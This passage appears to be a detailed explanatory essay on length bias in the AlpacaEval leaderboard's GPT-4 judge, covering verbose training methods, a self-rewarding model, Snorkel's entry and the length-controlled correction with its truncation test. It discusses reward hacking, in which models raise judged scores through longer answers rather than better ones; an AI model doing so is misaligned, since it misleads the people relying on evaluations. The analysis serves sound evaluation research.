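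That single judge agreed with people more often than the noisy pool did on existing answers, but its verdicts diverged from theirs once models were optimised against it. The team attributed the difference to consistency, because the scoring model could imitate GPT-4's steady verdicts more easily than people's erratic ones. AlpacaEval's judge was also a single GPT-4 prompt without added noise. The paper's experiment provides no evidence about length in particular, but it was already a warning about this kind of judge in general, and nobody seems to have applied it to the leaderboard.

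AlpacaEval's README included a warning not to rely on the benchmark for important decisions, such as whether to release a model. The benchmark began as a development tool. A research team has little to gain from inflating scores when it is comparing versions of its own model, but outsiders have a reason to inflate theirs when the results are ranked publicly.

### What the maintainers changed instead

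AlpacaEval's maintainers took several smaller steps before they corrected the score:

| Step | Date | Effect on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt for the judge | Probably by 19 June 2023 | Part of the 1.0 judge's design |
| Caution about longer outputs | Before 3 January 2024 | None |
| Advice to avoid judges at or above 0.7 on length preference | Not recorded | None, except through the choice of judge |
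| New judge and baseline in AlpacaEval 2.0 | 3 January 2024 | New scores, still without a correction |

The maintainers adapted the prompt from another open-source project, Aviary, whose judge asks GPT-4 to rank the two answers. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the README records the results. Aviary's judge agreed with people 69.1% of the time and chose the longer answer in 70% of pairs. Randomising the order of the answers and making the output less random raised agreement to 69.8%, but also raised the preference for length to 73%. The maintainers then rewrote parts of the prompt to reduce that preference. The final judge chose the longer answer in 68% of pairs and agreed with people 69.2% of the time.

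The sequence shows how validation against these crowd workers could discourage a correction for length. Two improvements unrelated to length increased both the judge's agreement with people and its preference for long answers. The rewrite that reduced this preference came with slightly lower agreement. With about 650 instructions, all these differences are small enough to be noise, so they don't establish a real conflict. But the maintainers measured a judge's quality mainly by its agreement with the annotators, so they could not expect it to score better if it preferred long answers less than the annotators did.

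The finished GPT-4 judge probably existed by 19 June 2023, because a variant of it appears in the update log for that date. The caution can be dated only roughly, to some time before AlpacaEval 2.0 became the default in version 0.5 of the software, because it appears in the README for version 0.3.3 on PyPI, a public archive of Python packages. The sentence that presents AlpacaEval as an improvement on earlier methods also includes the concession that a preference for longer outputs remains a fundamental limitation.

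The 0.7 limit was meant to keep strongly biased judges off the recommended list. Aviary's original judge and the adapted version with 73% both exceeded it. But the limit is higher than the crowd workers' 0.64, so it allowed a judge to favour length more than the people it was supposed to imitate. It also applied to the judge's behaviour over a fixed collection of answers, and did not limit how much a single wordy model could gain.

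AlpacaEval 2.0 reduced the bias more or less by accident. Its maintainers wanted a cheaper judge and a harder baseline. They moved to GPT-4 Turbo, had it output a single token, and used its probabilities instead of a plain win or loss. According to the README, the last two changes had the "surprising effect" of making the judge less biased towards length.

The README doesn't explain why, but the use of probabilities may be one reason. Suppose a model's answers are exactly as good as the baseline's but a little longer, and the judge always gives them a 0.55 probability of being better. The 1.0 judge always reported its most likely verdict, so it would pick the longer answer every time, for a win rate of 100%. Under 2.0, the win rate would be 55%. Real judgments vary far more than in this invented example, but probabilities still limit the effect of length when it only slightly favors one of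 two similar answers.

The new baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, had the opposite effect on some models. Its stored answers were about 50% longer than GPT-4's and nearly twice as long as Claude 2's, according to the lengths Dubois and colleagues list. Models with a brief style now usually gave shorter answers than the baseline, so any remaining preference for length counted against them.

### Whether a method was missing

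The eventual correction used a regression based on older statistical methods. Dubois and colleagues trace the approach to 2010 work on causal inference and describe fitting it with standard software. AlpacaEval already stored the answers and judge's verdicts that such a regression needs.

The team already knew of the danger. The 2024 paper cites *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022), by Esin Durmus, Faisal Ladhak and Tatsunori Hashimoto, which studied an earlier generation of automatic evaluators, trained to score text without a reference answer. Some of these evaluators agreed with human annotators as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Even so, as Dubois and colleagues summarise the finding, length and perplexity (a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict) heavily distorted their scores. Hashimoto, who was also an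 author of AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval, had therefore helped to show, a year before the leaderboard existed, that an evaluator can agree with humans as well as they agree with each other and still have a serious length bias.

In 2023 the maintainers lacked a good way to tell whether a correction had improved anything. Their judge's ranking of nine models already correlated at 0.97 with the crowd workers' ranking, which left almost no room for a better score. Because the crowd workers also favoured long answers, a ranking corrected for length could have matched theirs less closely even if it was fairer.

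## How competition on the leaderboard exposed the problem

By the spring of 2024, outside developers had added more than 100 models to AlpacaEval, and the development tool had become a public contest. On 19 March 2024, the three models just below GPT-4 Turbo in raw win rate all wrote longer answers than it did. All three outranked Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released that month.

### Developers scored their own models

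According to the README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, developers who wanted a place on the leaderboard ran the whole evaluation themselves. They copied the project's code, wrote a short configuration file for their model, generated the answers and ran the judge. They then sent the answers, the verdicts and the new leaderboard row to the maintainers as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code. They could also generate the answers with other software and upload them.

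The maintainers lacked the resources to repeat this work for every entry, so they offered verification only to models in the top five. A developer had to contact them and supply a script and temporary access keys. A maintainer then generated new answers and ran the judge on them. This copy of the README dates from after March 2024, so the rule may be newer than the rest of the process.

Verification could catch invented answers or altered verdicts, but it did not correct the judge's preference for longer answers. If a maintainer reran a wordy model, it would still produce wordy answers, and the same judge would still favour them.

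The leaderboard also ranked each model together with the prompt and the method of generating answers that its developer chose. Some entries used best-of-16 selection.

### How training lengthens answers

Some models write much more than others partly because of how they are trained. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, tends to lengthen their answers. The chatbot learns to write answers that get a high score from a reward model, which is a model of annotators' preferences, as in the AlpacaFarm experiments.

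In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how length affects each step of training. They trained LLaMA-7B models on three public preference datasets: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and artificially generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD).

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
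| Pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The preferences favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models learned a much stronger link between length and preference. When a reward model was confidently wrong about a pair, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

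To calculate the last row, the team sorted answers into groups of similar length, measured how much the reward rose within each group, and divided the weighted average of those gains by the total gain. For WebGPT, the average was 0.02 and the total was 0.82, so almost all of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. The ratio is higher for Stack Exchange, possibly because those answers were already close to the maximum length.

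The team then removed the reward model and rewarded length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

This reward depends only on an answer's length and is highest when the answer has exactly the target length, which was between 120 and 200 tokens depending on the dataset. AlpacaFarm's simulated judges still preferred the resulting models to the starting models in 56% of comparisons for WebGPT, 59% for Stack Exchange and 64% for RLCD. Models trained with the real reward models did about equally well, at 58%, 58% and 63%. In direct comparisons with these models, the length-only models won 48% of the time on WebGPT and RLCD and 43% on Stack Exchange.

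Extra words were probably not the only reason for these wins. When the team took the longest of eight answers from each starting model, the judges preferred it in only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons. For WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer on average than those from length-only training, yet they won less often. Singhal and colleagues also note that longer answers are often more informative, so the judges were not necessarily wrong. The experiment used small models and AlpacaFarm's judges, so its percentages don't carry over to AlpacaEval. It does show that training can easily turn a mild preference for length into much longer answers.

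The growth in answer length was also hard to prevent. The team tried penalising length, skipping long outputs and keeping the model closer to its starting point. Answers still grew longer than the starting model's in every case, and the length penalty stopped training from working on two of the three datasets. Changing the preference data worked better on Stack Exchange. After the team balanced the pairs so that longer answers did not win more often, the model wrote shorter answers than before training, and the judges preferred its answers to the normally trained model's 57% of the time.

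Best-of-16 can lengthen answers without any further training. If the scoring model gives higher scores to longer answers, the winner among sixteen will tend to be a long one. When scores and lengths both follow a bell curve, the average increase is

extra length = correlation × 1.77 × standard deviation of length

The number 1.77 is how many standard deviations the highest of sixteen random draws lies above the average. Suppose a model's answers to some instruction average 1,500 characters with a standard deviation of 300. With the 0.72 correlation from WebGPT, the selected answer would average about 1,880 characters. With a correlation of 0.2, it would average about 1,610. (The lengths are invented.)

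### Open models that outscored GPT-4

The best open model in AlpacaEval 1.0's sample table, Guanaco-65B, was more than 20 points behind GPT-4. According to the README, the gap between open models and OpenAI's was larger on AlpacaEval than on other leaderboards. By November 2023, that gap had disappeared for some models.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, introduced Tülu 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They also listed answer lengths, in order to see how DPO affected verbosity. These are some of their results, with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge on AlpacaEval:

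| Model | Average length | AlpacaEval 1.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,090 | 91.2% | 9.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 1,416 | 91.8% | 8.39 |
| Xwin-LM 13B | 2,748 | 91.0% | 7.01 |
| Zephyr-Beta 7B | 2,721 | 86.3% | 7.35 |
| Tülu 2 70B before DPO | 1,011 | 86.6% | 7.49 |
| Tülu 2 70B after DPO | 1,414 | 95.1% | 7.89 |

Xwin-LM 13B was level with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval but more than two points behind it on MT-Bench. Its answers were two and a half times as long as GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Ivison and colleagues found it curious that Tülu 2 beat most of the GPT models on AlpacaEval but lost to all of them on MT-Bench.

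Length is one likely reason for the mismatch, but the weak baseline, text-davinci-003, may be another. Strong models beat it on nine instructions out of ten, so their ranking depended on the few they lost. Both benchmarks also rely on GPT-4, and MT-Bench had no correction for length either.

DPO raised the win rate at every model size, but the gains did not follow the increase in length. The 7B model's answers grew by 15% and its win rate rose by 11.2 points, while the 70B model's answers grew by 40% and its win rate rose by 8.5 points. This may be partly because the larger model started closer to 100%. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests mostly changed little, and accuracy on multilingual questions fell.

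The team reported that DPO made its models more verbose and cited earlier work that had found the same. It added that its models still seemed "dramatically less verbose" than other open models, and left the reasons for future work.

### A model that rewarded itself

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, January 2024) describes a model that judged its own answers during training. The team, from Meta and New York University, started with Llama 2 70B. After an initial round of ordinary training, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of five. The team used the best and worst answers as a pair for DPO, then repeated the process with the improved model.

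| Stage | Average answer length | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 (initial training) | 1,092 | 9.94% |
| Iteration 2 | 1,552 | 15.38% |
| Iteration 3 | 2,552 | 20.44% |

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" (2024) reported in its abstract that the last version of its model outscored Claude 2 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. The model scored 20.44%, compared with 17.19% for Claude 2 and 15.76% for GPT-4. Its answers were more than twice as long as those of the model's first version.

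The grading prompt contained no instruction to favor longer answers. It reserved the fifth point for answers with no extraneous information and assigned four points to answers that could be more concise. Either the model didn't apply these criteria strictly, or the longer answers contained enough useful material to satisfy them.

A judge also influenced when training stopped. Every 200 steps, Claude 2 compared the model's latest answers with its previous ones, using AlpacaEval's prompt format, and the team chose a version based on these comparisons. This is a sensible way to avoid overtraining, but if the judge prefers longer answers, the team is more likely to keep a wordy version.

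Yuan and colleagues wrote that length "may be a factor in relative performance" and that its link to estimated quality needed more study, including in their own results. They also asked whether reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better, could occur in their setup. Their own preliminary reading of the answers supported the judge's verdicts. Such a check can confirm that people like the newer answers, but it can't show how much they like them because of their length.

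### Training on the longest examples

*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, February 2024) made length an explicit rule for choosing training data. The team, from the Swiss university EPFL, trained Llama-2-7B on only the 1,000 longest of the 52,000 answers in the Alpaca dataset. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained on LIMA, a hand-picked set of the same size, in 46.3% of comparisons and preferred the LIMA model in 28.3%.

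The team had a reason for the rule that didn't depend on the judge. Longer examples usually contain more information, and a model can't memorise them as easily. But the authors also knew that GPT-4 might simply be rewarding length, and they ran several tests of this. Their AlpacaEval 2.0 results for Llama-2-7B include these:

| Training data | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 586 | 2.74% |
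| LIMA, 1,000 examples | 1,360 | 2.74% |
| 1,000 longest Alpaca examples | 1,810 | 3.16% |
| The same 1,000, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 1,732 | 6.00% |
| Rewritten examples, with random noise added during training | 1,801 | 7.88% |
| The same model, with a higher output limit | 2,478 | 7.83% |

Length alone did not guarantee a higher score. The LIMA model wrote more than twice as much as the model trained on all of Alpaca but scored the same. Rewriting the examples and adding noise more than doubled the win rate without making the answers longer. The rewriting may have helped for another reason, because the prompt suggested adding bullet points. According to the README, AlpacaEval's first GPT-4 judge chose the answer with a list 69% of the time when the other had none.

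Zhao and colleagues took the last row as evidence that longer answers don't raise the score, but the test is weak because a higher limit can lengthen only answers that had already reached the old limit of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters. Those answers were probably rambling or repetitive, and extra text would not have helped them. The result is little help in predicting how a judge would choose between a 1,000-character answer and a 1,500-character one.

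Another experiment was a more direct test. The team used prompts to bring answers from models based on Mistral-7B to similar lengths. The model trained on long examples averaged 158 tokens when asked for as few words as possible, and a competitor trained on highly rated examples averaged 143 when asked for several paragraphs. Both GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 still preferred the model trained on long examples. The prompts may have changed more than length, but the result is fair evidence of a real improvement.

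"Long Is More for Alignment" overstates its results when it calls its evidence conclusive and claims improvement across all its evaluation methods. On MT-Bench, the Llama-2-7B model trained on the longest examples scored 3.96, against 3.95 for LIMA, and the Mistral version scored 5.80, against LIMA's 6.18. Training on the longest examples therefore did well in pairwise comparisons but had no clear advantage when GPT-4 graded answers one at a time.

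### Complaints in public

The research literature barely mentions the public complaints. In their 2024 paper, Dubois and colleagues thank the "Twitter ML community" for emphasising the need for evaluations that control for length, but they don't describe the complaints or mention any particular disagreement with Chatbot Arena.

They do cite a post on X by a user called Teortaxes. Its ID number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to 25 January 2024, three weeks after the release of AlpacaEval 2.0. But they cite it for a proposed correction, so by then at least one critic had gone beyond complaining and suggested a fix. The developers' own papers are more specific about what looked wrong. Ivison's team had reported the mismatch with MT-Bench in November 2023, and Yuan's team had raised the question of length in January 2024.

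### The leaderboard before and after correction

A week after the length-controlled win rate became the default, the maintainers took the snapshot that appears in the 2024 paper. It lists the top fifteen and bottom five models by corrected score. The paper gives each model's change in rank, from which its old position follows:

| Model | Average characters | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate | Raw rank | Corrected rank |
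|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Snorkel's Mistral model, best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | 2 | 10 |
| Contextual's Mistral model | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | 3 | 11 |
| Yi-34B-Chat with PairRM | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% | 4 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | 7 | 2 |
| Samba-CoE, best-of-16 | 1,578 | 27.0% | 31.5% | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 1,549 | 26.5% | 36.6% | 9 | 4 |
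| Samba-CoE | 1,469 | 21.8% | 27.6% | 14 | 15 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | 29 | 9 |

Snorkel's entry ranked 27 places above the June 2023 version of GPT-4 before the length correction and one place below it afterward. Its answers were on average well over twice as long as GPT-4's. The two corrected scores differ by only 0.2 points, which puts the models about level.

Most scores in the table went up because most models wrote less than the baseline. Samba-CoE's win rate rose by 5.8 points, but the model dropped a place because others rose more. Scores at the bottom of the table are close together, so Guanaco-13B fell twelve places after losing half a point.

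The two Samba-CoE entries allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain from best-of-16 selection came from length. Picking from sixteen answers raised the raw win rate by 5.2 points and the length-corrected win rate by 3.9. If the correction is about right, three quarters of the gain came from something other than length. But the selected answers were only 7% longer, so Samba-CoE is a poor guide to entries like Snorkel's.

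### Whether anyone meant to exploit the judge

Developers would be gaming the leaderboard if they made answers longer because the judge rewards length. The easiest way to do this is to ask for detail in the prompt, which Dubois and colleagues later showed could raise a score considerably. None of the developers' papers describes doing this to climb the leaderboard.

Selection can produce the same result without such a plan. Suppose a team trains ten equally good versions of a model that differ in average response length, and submits the one with the highest win rate. It will probably submit one of the wordier versions, even if it never looked at length. When many teams do this, long-winded models fill the top of the leaderboard, because teams submit and publicise the versions that score well.

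A model may also have become wordier as it improved, for example because training taught it to explain answers it used to state in one sentence. Its higher win rate is then partly deserved. A model can both improve and be selected for length, and the leaderboard shows only the combined effect on its win rate.

Dubois and colleagues observe that open models with preference training lost the most places in the snapshot, while proprietary models, which often write less, mostly gained. They say only that this is consistent with open models having exploited the bias. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that use of the leaderboard "revealed" that AI systems could game it significantly. This claim is about what was possible and doesn't imply that anyone gamed the leaderboard on purpose.

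The rank changes don't show what developers intended. If the judge favours length, the correction lowers the score of a model that writes more than the baseline, whatever the reason for its long answers. Open models didn't always lose places, since Qwen1.5-72B-Chat gained five. Guanaco-13B lost twelve, but its family was already in AlpacaEval 1.0's sample table, so its developers probably didn't design it to win on that leaderboard.

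## How a correction was proposed, built and adopted in early 2024

Snorkel AI asked for the correction, and its own best-of-16 entry later fell from second place to tenth under the corrected score. In the weeks after AlpacaEval 2.0 came out on 3 January 2024, at least three people outside the Stanford team published ways to adjust its scores for length. The maintainers compared these proposals with a regression, which they made the default on 12 March.

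### From Snorkel's model to a new default

On 24 January, Snorkel AI (2024), which sells software for building training data, announced that its model had reached second place on AlpacaEval 2.0, behind GPT-4 Turbo. The company had started with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. For each prompt in a set of 20,000, the model wrote five answers, and a separate model, PairRM, ranked them. The team then applied DPO to the top and bottom answers, and ran the whole cycle three times.

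In the model's description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Snorkel AI acknowledged that the AlpacaEval judge was biased towards longer responses and that PairRM might be too. Training on PairRM's choices had made the model's answers longer, which could be one reason for its high rank. Snorkel AI listed controlling response length as possible future work.

On 25 January, one day after Snorkel's announcement, the X user Teortaxes posted a "length-normalized" AlpacaEval 2.0, the earliest known proposal for a correction. The timing may be a coincidence.

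The next proposal came from Snorkel AI. In *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024), the engineer Hoang Tran recalls that his team noticed the bias and opened an issue, a public request for a change, on AlpacaEval's GitHub page. Dubois and colleagues credit the idea of a length-balanced win rate to Viet Hoang Tran Duong and cite issue 225. Tran and Duong are almost certainly the same person, since the account that submitted Snorkel's model description on 22 January (*Create README.md*) is named viethoangtranduong and carries the Snorkel AI organisation's label.

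Tran's account dates from 9 April, after his model had dropped on the leaderboard, and it presents the company in a good light. But the basic facts support his account. His request is public, the maintainers thanked him for it, and the change lowered the score of his team's model by almost five points.

Balázs Galambosi, an independent researcher, replied in the same issue with what he called an "advanced" length-normalised version. This built on Teortaxes's approach rather than Duong's. He later became second author of the paper on the new score, and was the only one of its four authors from outside Stanford.

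| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | AlpacaEval 2.0 becomes the default |
| 24 January | Snorkel AI announces second place |
| 25 January | Teortaxes posts a length-normalised version |
| Between 3 January and 12 March | Duong opens issue 225, and Galambosi replies |
| 12 March | The length-controlled win rate becomes the default |
| 6 April | Dubois, Galambosi, Liang and Hashimoto publish the paper |

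The dates in the fourth row are limits because Dubois and colleagues date both contributions only to 2024. The limits are based on the fact that both contributions concern version 2.0 and on Tran's description of the new score as a response to his request. The maintainers changed the leaderboard 25 days before they published the paper, so neither publication nor peer review delayed the correction.

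### Dividing by length

Length normalisation divides the raw win rate by a function of answer length. This lowers a model's score if it writes more than the baseline and raises it if it writes less.

Dubois's team tried several such functions, including plain division by length. The best one used the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

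The input was the average difference in length between the model's answers and the baseline's, divided by a constant called the temperature, which sets how large a difference has to be to matter much. One way to write the result is

length-normalised score = raw win rate / (2 × logistic(average difference / temperature))

The logistic function equals one half at zero, so the factor of 2 leaves the score unchanged for a model that writes as much as the baseline. If the temperature is 1,000 characters and a model wins 60% of its comparisons with answers that average 1,000 characters longer than the baseline's, the divisor is 2 × 0.73 = 1.46 and the score falls to 41%.

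This is simple enough to calculate in a spreadsheet, but the result is no longer a win rate. In the same example, swapping the model and the baseline gives a raw win rate of 40% and answers that are 1,000 characters shorter. The divisor is then 0.54 and the score is 74%. The two scores should add up to 100% but add up to 115%. A terse model with a raw win rate of 80% would get an impossible 149%. (The figures are invented.)

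The method also uses one average length per model. If a model writes long essays on history and single lines of code, its average may match the baseline's. The division then does not change the model's score, even if the judge rewarded every essay for its length.

### Averaging over longer and shorter answers

Duong's length-balanced win rate uses stratification, a standard statistical technique. The metric splits a model's answers into those longer and those shorter than the baseline's answer to the same instruction, calculates a win rate for each group, and averages the two with equal weight.

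Suppose a model writes the longer answer to 700 of the 805 instructions and wins 60% of those, but wins 30% of the other 105. Its raw win rate is about 56%, while its length-balanced win rate is the average of 60% and 30%, or 45%. Because both groups count equally, a model can no longer raise its score simply by writing the longer answer more often.

Averaging the two groups balances length only roughly, because the length gaps in the two groups can differ in size. If a wordy model's longer answers exceed the baseline's by 1,500 characters and its shorter ones fall below by only 100, the average still reflects a large advantage in length.

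Small groups are a more serious problem. If a model writes a shorter answer to only five instructions, those five answers determine half of its score. Changing one verdict among them moves the length-balanced win rate by ten points, but moves the raw win rate by only about 0.12 points. The wordiest models most need a correction, but they also have the fewest short answers. Dubois and colleagues identify this instability as the method's main weakness.

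### The regression that the maintainers adopted

The third method predicts the judge's verdict on each instruction, then changes one input to the prediction, the difference in length between the two answers.

Dubois's team used a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting probabilities. For a single model, with p(x) again for the judge's probability of preferring its answer on instruction x, the formula is

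p(x) ≈ logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term is a single number that measures how good the model is relative to the baseline, apart from the other two influences. It is zero for the baseline.

The length term depends on how the two answers to an instruction differ in length:

length term = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model follow length. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the differences on a common scale, and two answers of equal length still give zero. The function tanh is another S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The team chose it because each further increase in length should matter less.

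The instruction term accounts for differences in how hard the instructions are for the baseline. If GPT-4 Turbo is weak at some kind of puzzle, most models will do better than usual on those instructions, whatever the length of their answers. The term multiplies the instruction's difficulty, γ, by a number, ψ, for how closely the model's results follow that difficulty. It makes the estimates more precise by explaining variation that would otherwise look like noise.

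Once the regression is fitted, the correction itself takes one step. The program sets the length term to zero and averages the remaining predictions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(model term + instruction term) over the 805 instructions

If a hypothetical model is exactly as good as the baseline, its model and instruction terms are 0. With a length coefficient of 0.8 and an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, and the predicted win rate is logistic(0.61), or about 65%. Without the length term, the prediction is logistic(0), or 50%.

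A second invented model is better than the baseline but brief. Its model term is 0.4 and its answer is one standard deviation shorter.

| | Model term | Length term | Predicted win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy model | 0 | +0.61 | 65% | 50% |
| Brief model | 0.4 | −0.61 | 45% | 60% |

The correction turns the wordy model's 20-point lead into a lead of about 10 points for the brief model. Doubling the wordy model's extra length to two standard deviations would raise its predicted win rate only from 65% to 68%, because tanh has almost levelled off.

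The formula preserves the two properties that length normalisation loses. When the baseline is compared with itself, all three terms are zero, so it scores 50%. When a model and the baseline swap places, every term changes sign, so a score of 60% becomes 40%.

It can also predict the win rate between two models that the judge never compared, using the difference between their model terms. If those terms are −0.4 and −1.0 and the instruction terms are negligible, the first model should beat the second about 65% of the time, since logistic(0.6) is 0.65. Dubois and colleagues used this to predict the whole leaderboard with any other model on it as the baseline.

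### How the fit tells length from quality

The regression estimates φ from variation across a model's own answers, so one average length and one win rate per model would not be enough. Over 805 instructions, a model will sometimes write more than the baseline and sometimes less. φ is positive if the judge's probability of preferring the model tends to be higher where the model wrote relatively more. If that probability doesn't change with length, φ stays near zero and the correction has almost no effect.

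Dubois's team fitted the regression in two stages. They first estimated each instruction's difficulty from all the models together, with ψ fixed at one. They then kept those difficulties and estimated the other three numbers (the model term, φ and ψ) for each model separately. With M models and N instructions, this means estimating 3M + N numbers from M × N verdicts, or 1,105 numbers from 80,500 verdicts for 100 models and 805 instructions. To guard against overfitting on smaller sets, the team also used cross-validation, which checks predictions on data left out of the fit, and a penalty on large coefficients.

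The team fitted the second stage separately because estimating everything jointly would have slightly changed every existing score each time somebody added a model. Contributors now submit their model's fitted coefficients along with its answers and verdicts, according to the README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

The team treats length as a mediator, meaning that a model affects the judge's verdict partly through the length of its answers. The length-controlled win rate is meant to estimate only the model's direct effect, which comes from the quality of its answers.

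However, answer length can be related to quality. A model may write at length on subjects it knows well and briefly on those it doesn't. Its longer answers will then win more often because their content is better. Because of this, the regression will raise φ, and setting the length term to zero will take away some credit that the model deserved. The instruction term prevents this only where an instruction is easy or hard for models in general, so it cannot account for one model's particular strengths.

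The method removes as much of the judge's preference for long answers as the fit attributes to length, including any part that came from useful content. The team therefore had to test whether the new scores were better than the old ones.

### Asking models for more or less detail

Dubois and colleagues call a metric length gameable if a model's score changes a lot when its prompt asks for longer or shorter answers. They ran several models three times, once with the ordinary prompt, once with "Answer with as much detail as possible" added, and once with a request to be as concise as possible while still including all the necessary information.

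The results for GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, were these:

| Prompt | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| Ordinary | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The same model's raw win rate varied by 41 points across runs, while its corrected win rate varied by less than 10. A single sentence in the prompt had added 14 points to the raw win rate, more than the 13 points that separated second place from fourteenth in the 19 March snapshot.

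Weaker models could also gain. Dubois's team found that Claude 2.1's raw score rose significantly when the prompt asked for detail. After the correction, the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same regardless of the prompt.

The team measured gameability as the normalised standard deviation of a model's three scores. If one divides by the average score, GPT-4 Turbo's figure is about 38% before the correction and 9% after it. Across the models in the test, the figure fell from 25% to 10%. The README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces gives a fall from about 21% to about 6%. It also gives the raw ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena as 0.93 in one place and 0.94, the paper's figure, in another. These differences are too small to affect the conclusion.

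Zero gameability would not be ideal. GPT-4 Turbo still lost eight points when it answered concisely, and some of that loss may be fair, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful. A score that did not depend on the answers at all would have zero gameability, so the prompt test means little without a second test of whether the ranking is right.

### Cutting answers short on purpose

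A correction that raises models' scores to offset short answers creates a new way to cheat. A developer could look at the judge's verdicts, keep the few answers that clearly beat the baseline at about the same length, and cut all the others down to a few characters. The cut answers would lose, but a regression without safeguards would attribute the losses to length and predict that the model would have done well with longer answers.

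Dubois and colleagues tried this on answers from GPT-4. The damaged set had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but the regression without a safeguard raised it to 25.9%. The team then added a weak penalty on the size of φ, so that the regression attributes bad results to the model first and uses length only to explain what remains. The penalty lowered the damaged set's score to 12.2% and had almost no effect on ordinary models.

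The safeguard was only partial, since 12.2% is still more than three times the raw score. But the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a length-controlled win rate of 30.2% with its answers intact, so a developer who cut a similar model's answers would have lowered its score.

Duong's method failed this test badly. Truncation raised the length-balanced win rate to about 44.5%, 40.8 points above the raw score. In an invented example, 30 intact answers are slightly longer than the baseline's and win 90% of the time, while the other 775 are shorter and always lose. The raw win rate is 3.4%, but the length-balanced rate is 45% because it averages the longer group's 90% and the shorter group's 0% equally.

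Length normalisation held up best, with a gain of only 3.6 points. It multiplies the score of a model with short answers, so a low score gains few points even when it roughly doubles.

### Choosing between the three

The comparison by Dubois's team puts the methods side by side. The third column below is calculated from the rounded correlations for 38 models.

| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Typical disagreement, in places | Gameability | Points gained by truncation |
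|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 3.8 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 3.5 | 15% | 40.8 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 3.1 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 2.2 | 10% | 8.5 |

The zero in the last column is true by definition, because the team measured each gain from the raw score of the truncated answers.

The regression beats the length-balanced win rate on every measure. Its advantage over length normalisation is less clear. Normalisation resists truncation better and also improves on the raw score in the other two tests, and Dubois and colleagues wrote that it did "surprisingly well". They preferred the regression because it estimates a defined quantity, behaves like a win rate and did slightly better on everything except truncation.

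The evidence for the higher correlation is only suggestive. When the team resampled the data to compare the length-controlled ranking with the raw one, the p-value was 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The gap between the regression and normalisation is half as large, so it is probably even less certain. The team also tested several formulas against the same Arena ranking, which tends to overstate the correlation of whichever formula scores best. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) put the correlation of the length-controlled score at 0.908 over 20 top models.

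The fall in gameability is the stronger evidence that the correction worked as intended, because it is much larger and does not depend on the Arena.

On these figures, a simple division would have achieved half of the improvement in correlation and about two thirds of the improvement in gameability. Teortaxes had proposed such a correction on 25 January, 47 days before the default changed. The maintainers could probably have adopted something like it sooner, but scores could then have exceeded 100%, and the maintainers might have had to change the leaderboard a second time.

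### What made the repair quick

The regression needs only the length of each answer and the judge's verdict on it, and AlpacaEval already had both for more than 100 models. For each model, the project keeps a public file with the instruction, the baseline's answer, the model's answer and the judge's preference. Outside developers had supplied much of this material when they entered the contest that made the bias easy to see.

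The maintainers could therefore rescore the whole leaderboard without running the judge again. Users could do the same for models they had already evaluated. According to the README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, they had to update the software and run one command with an option that recalculates only the metrics.

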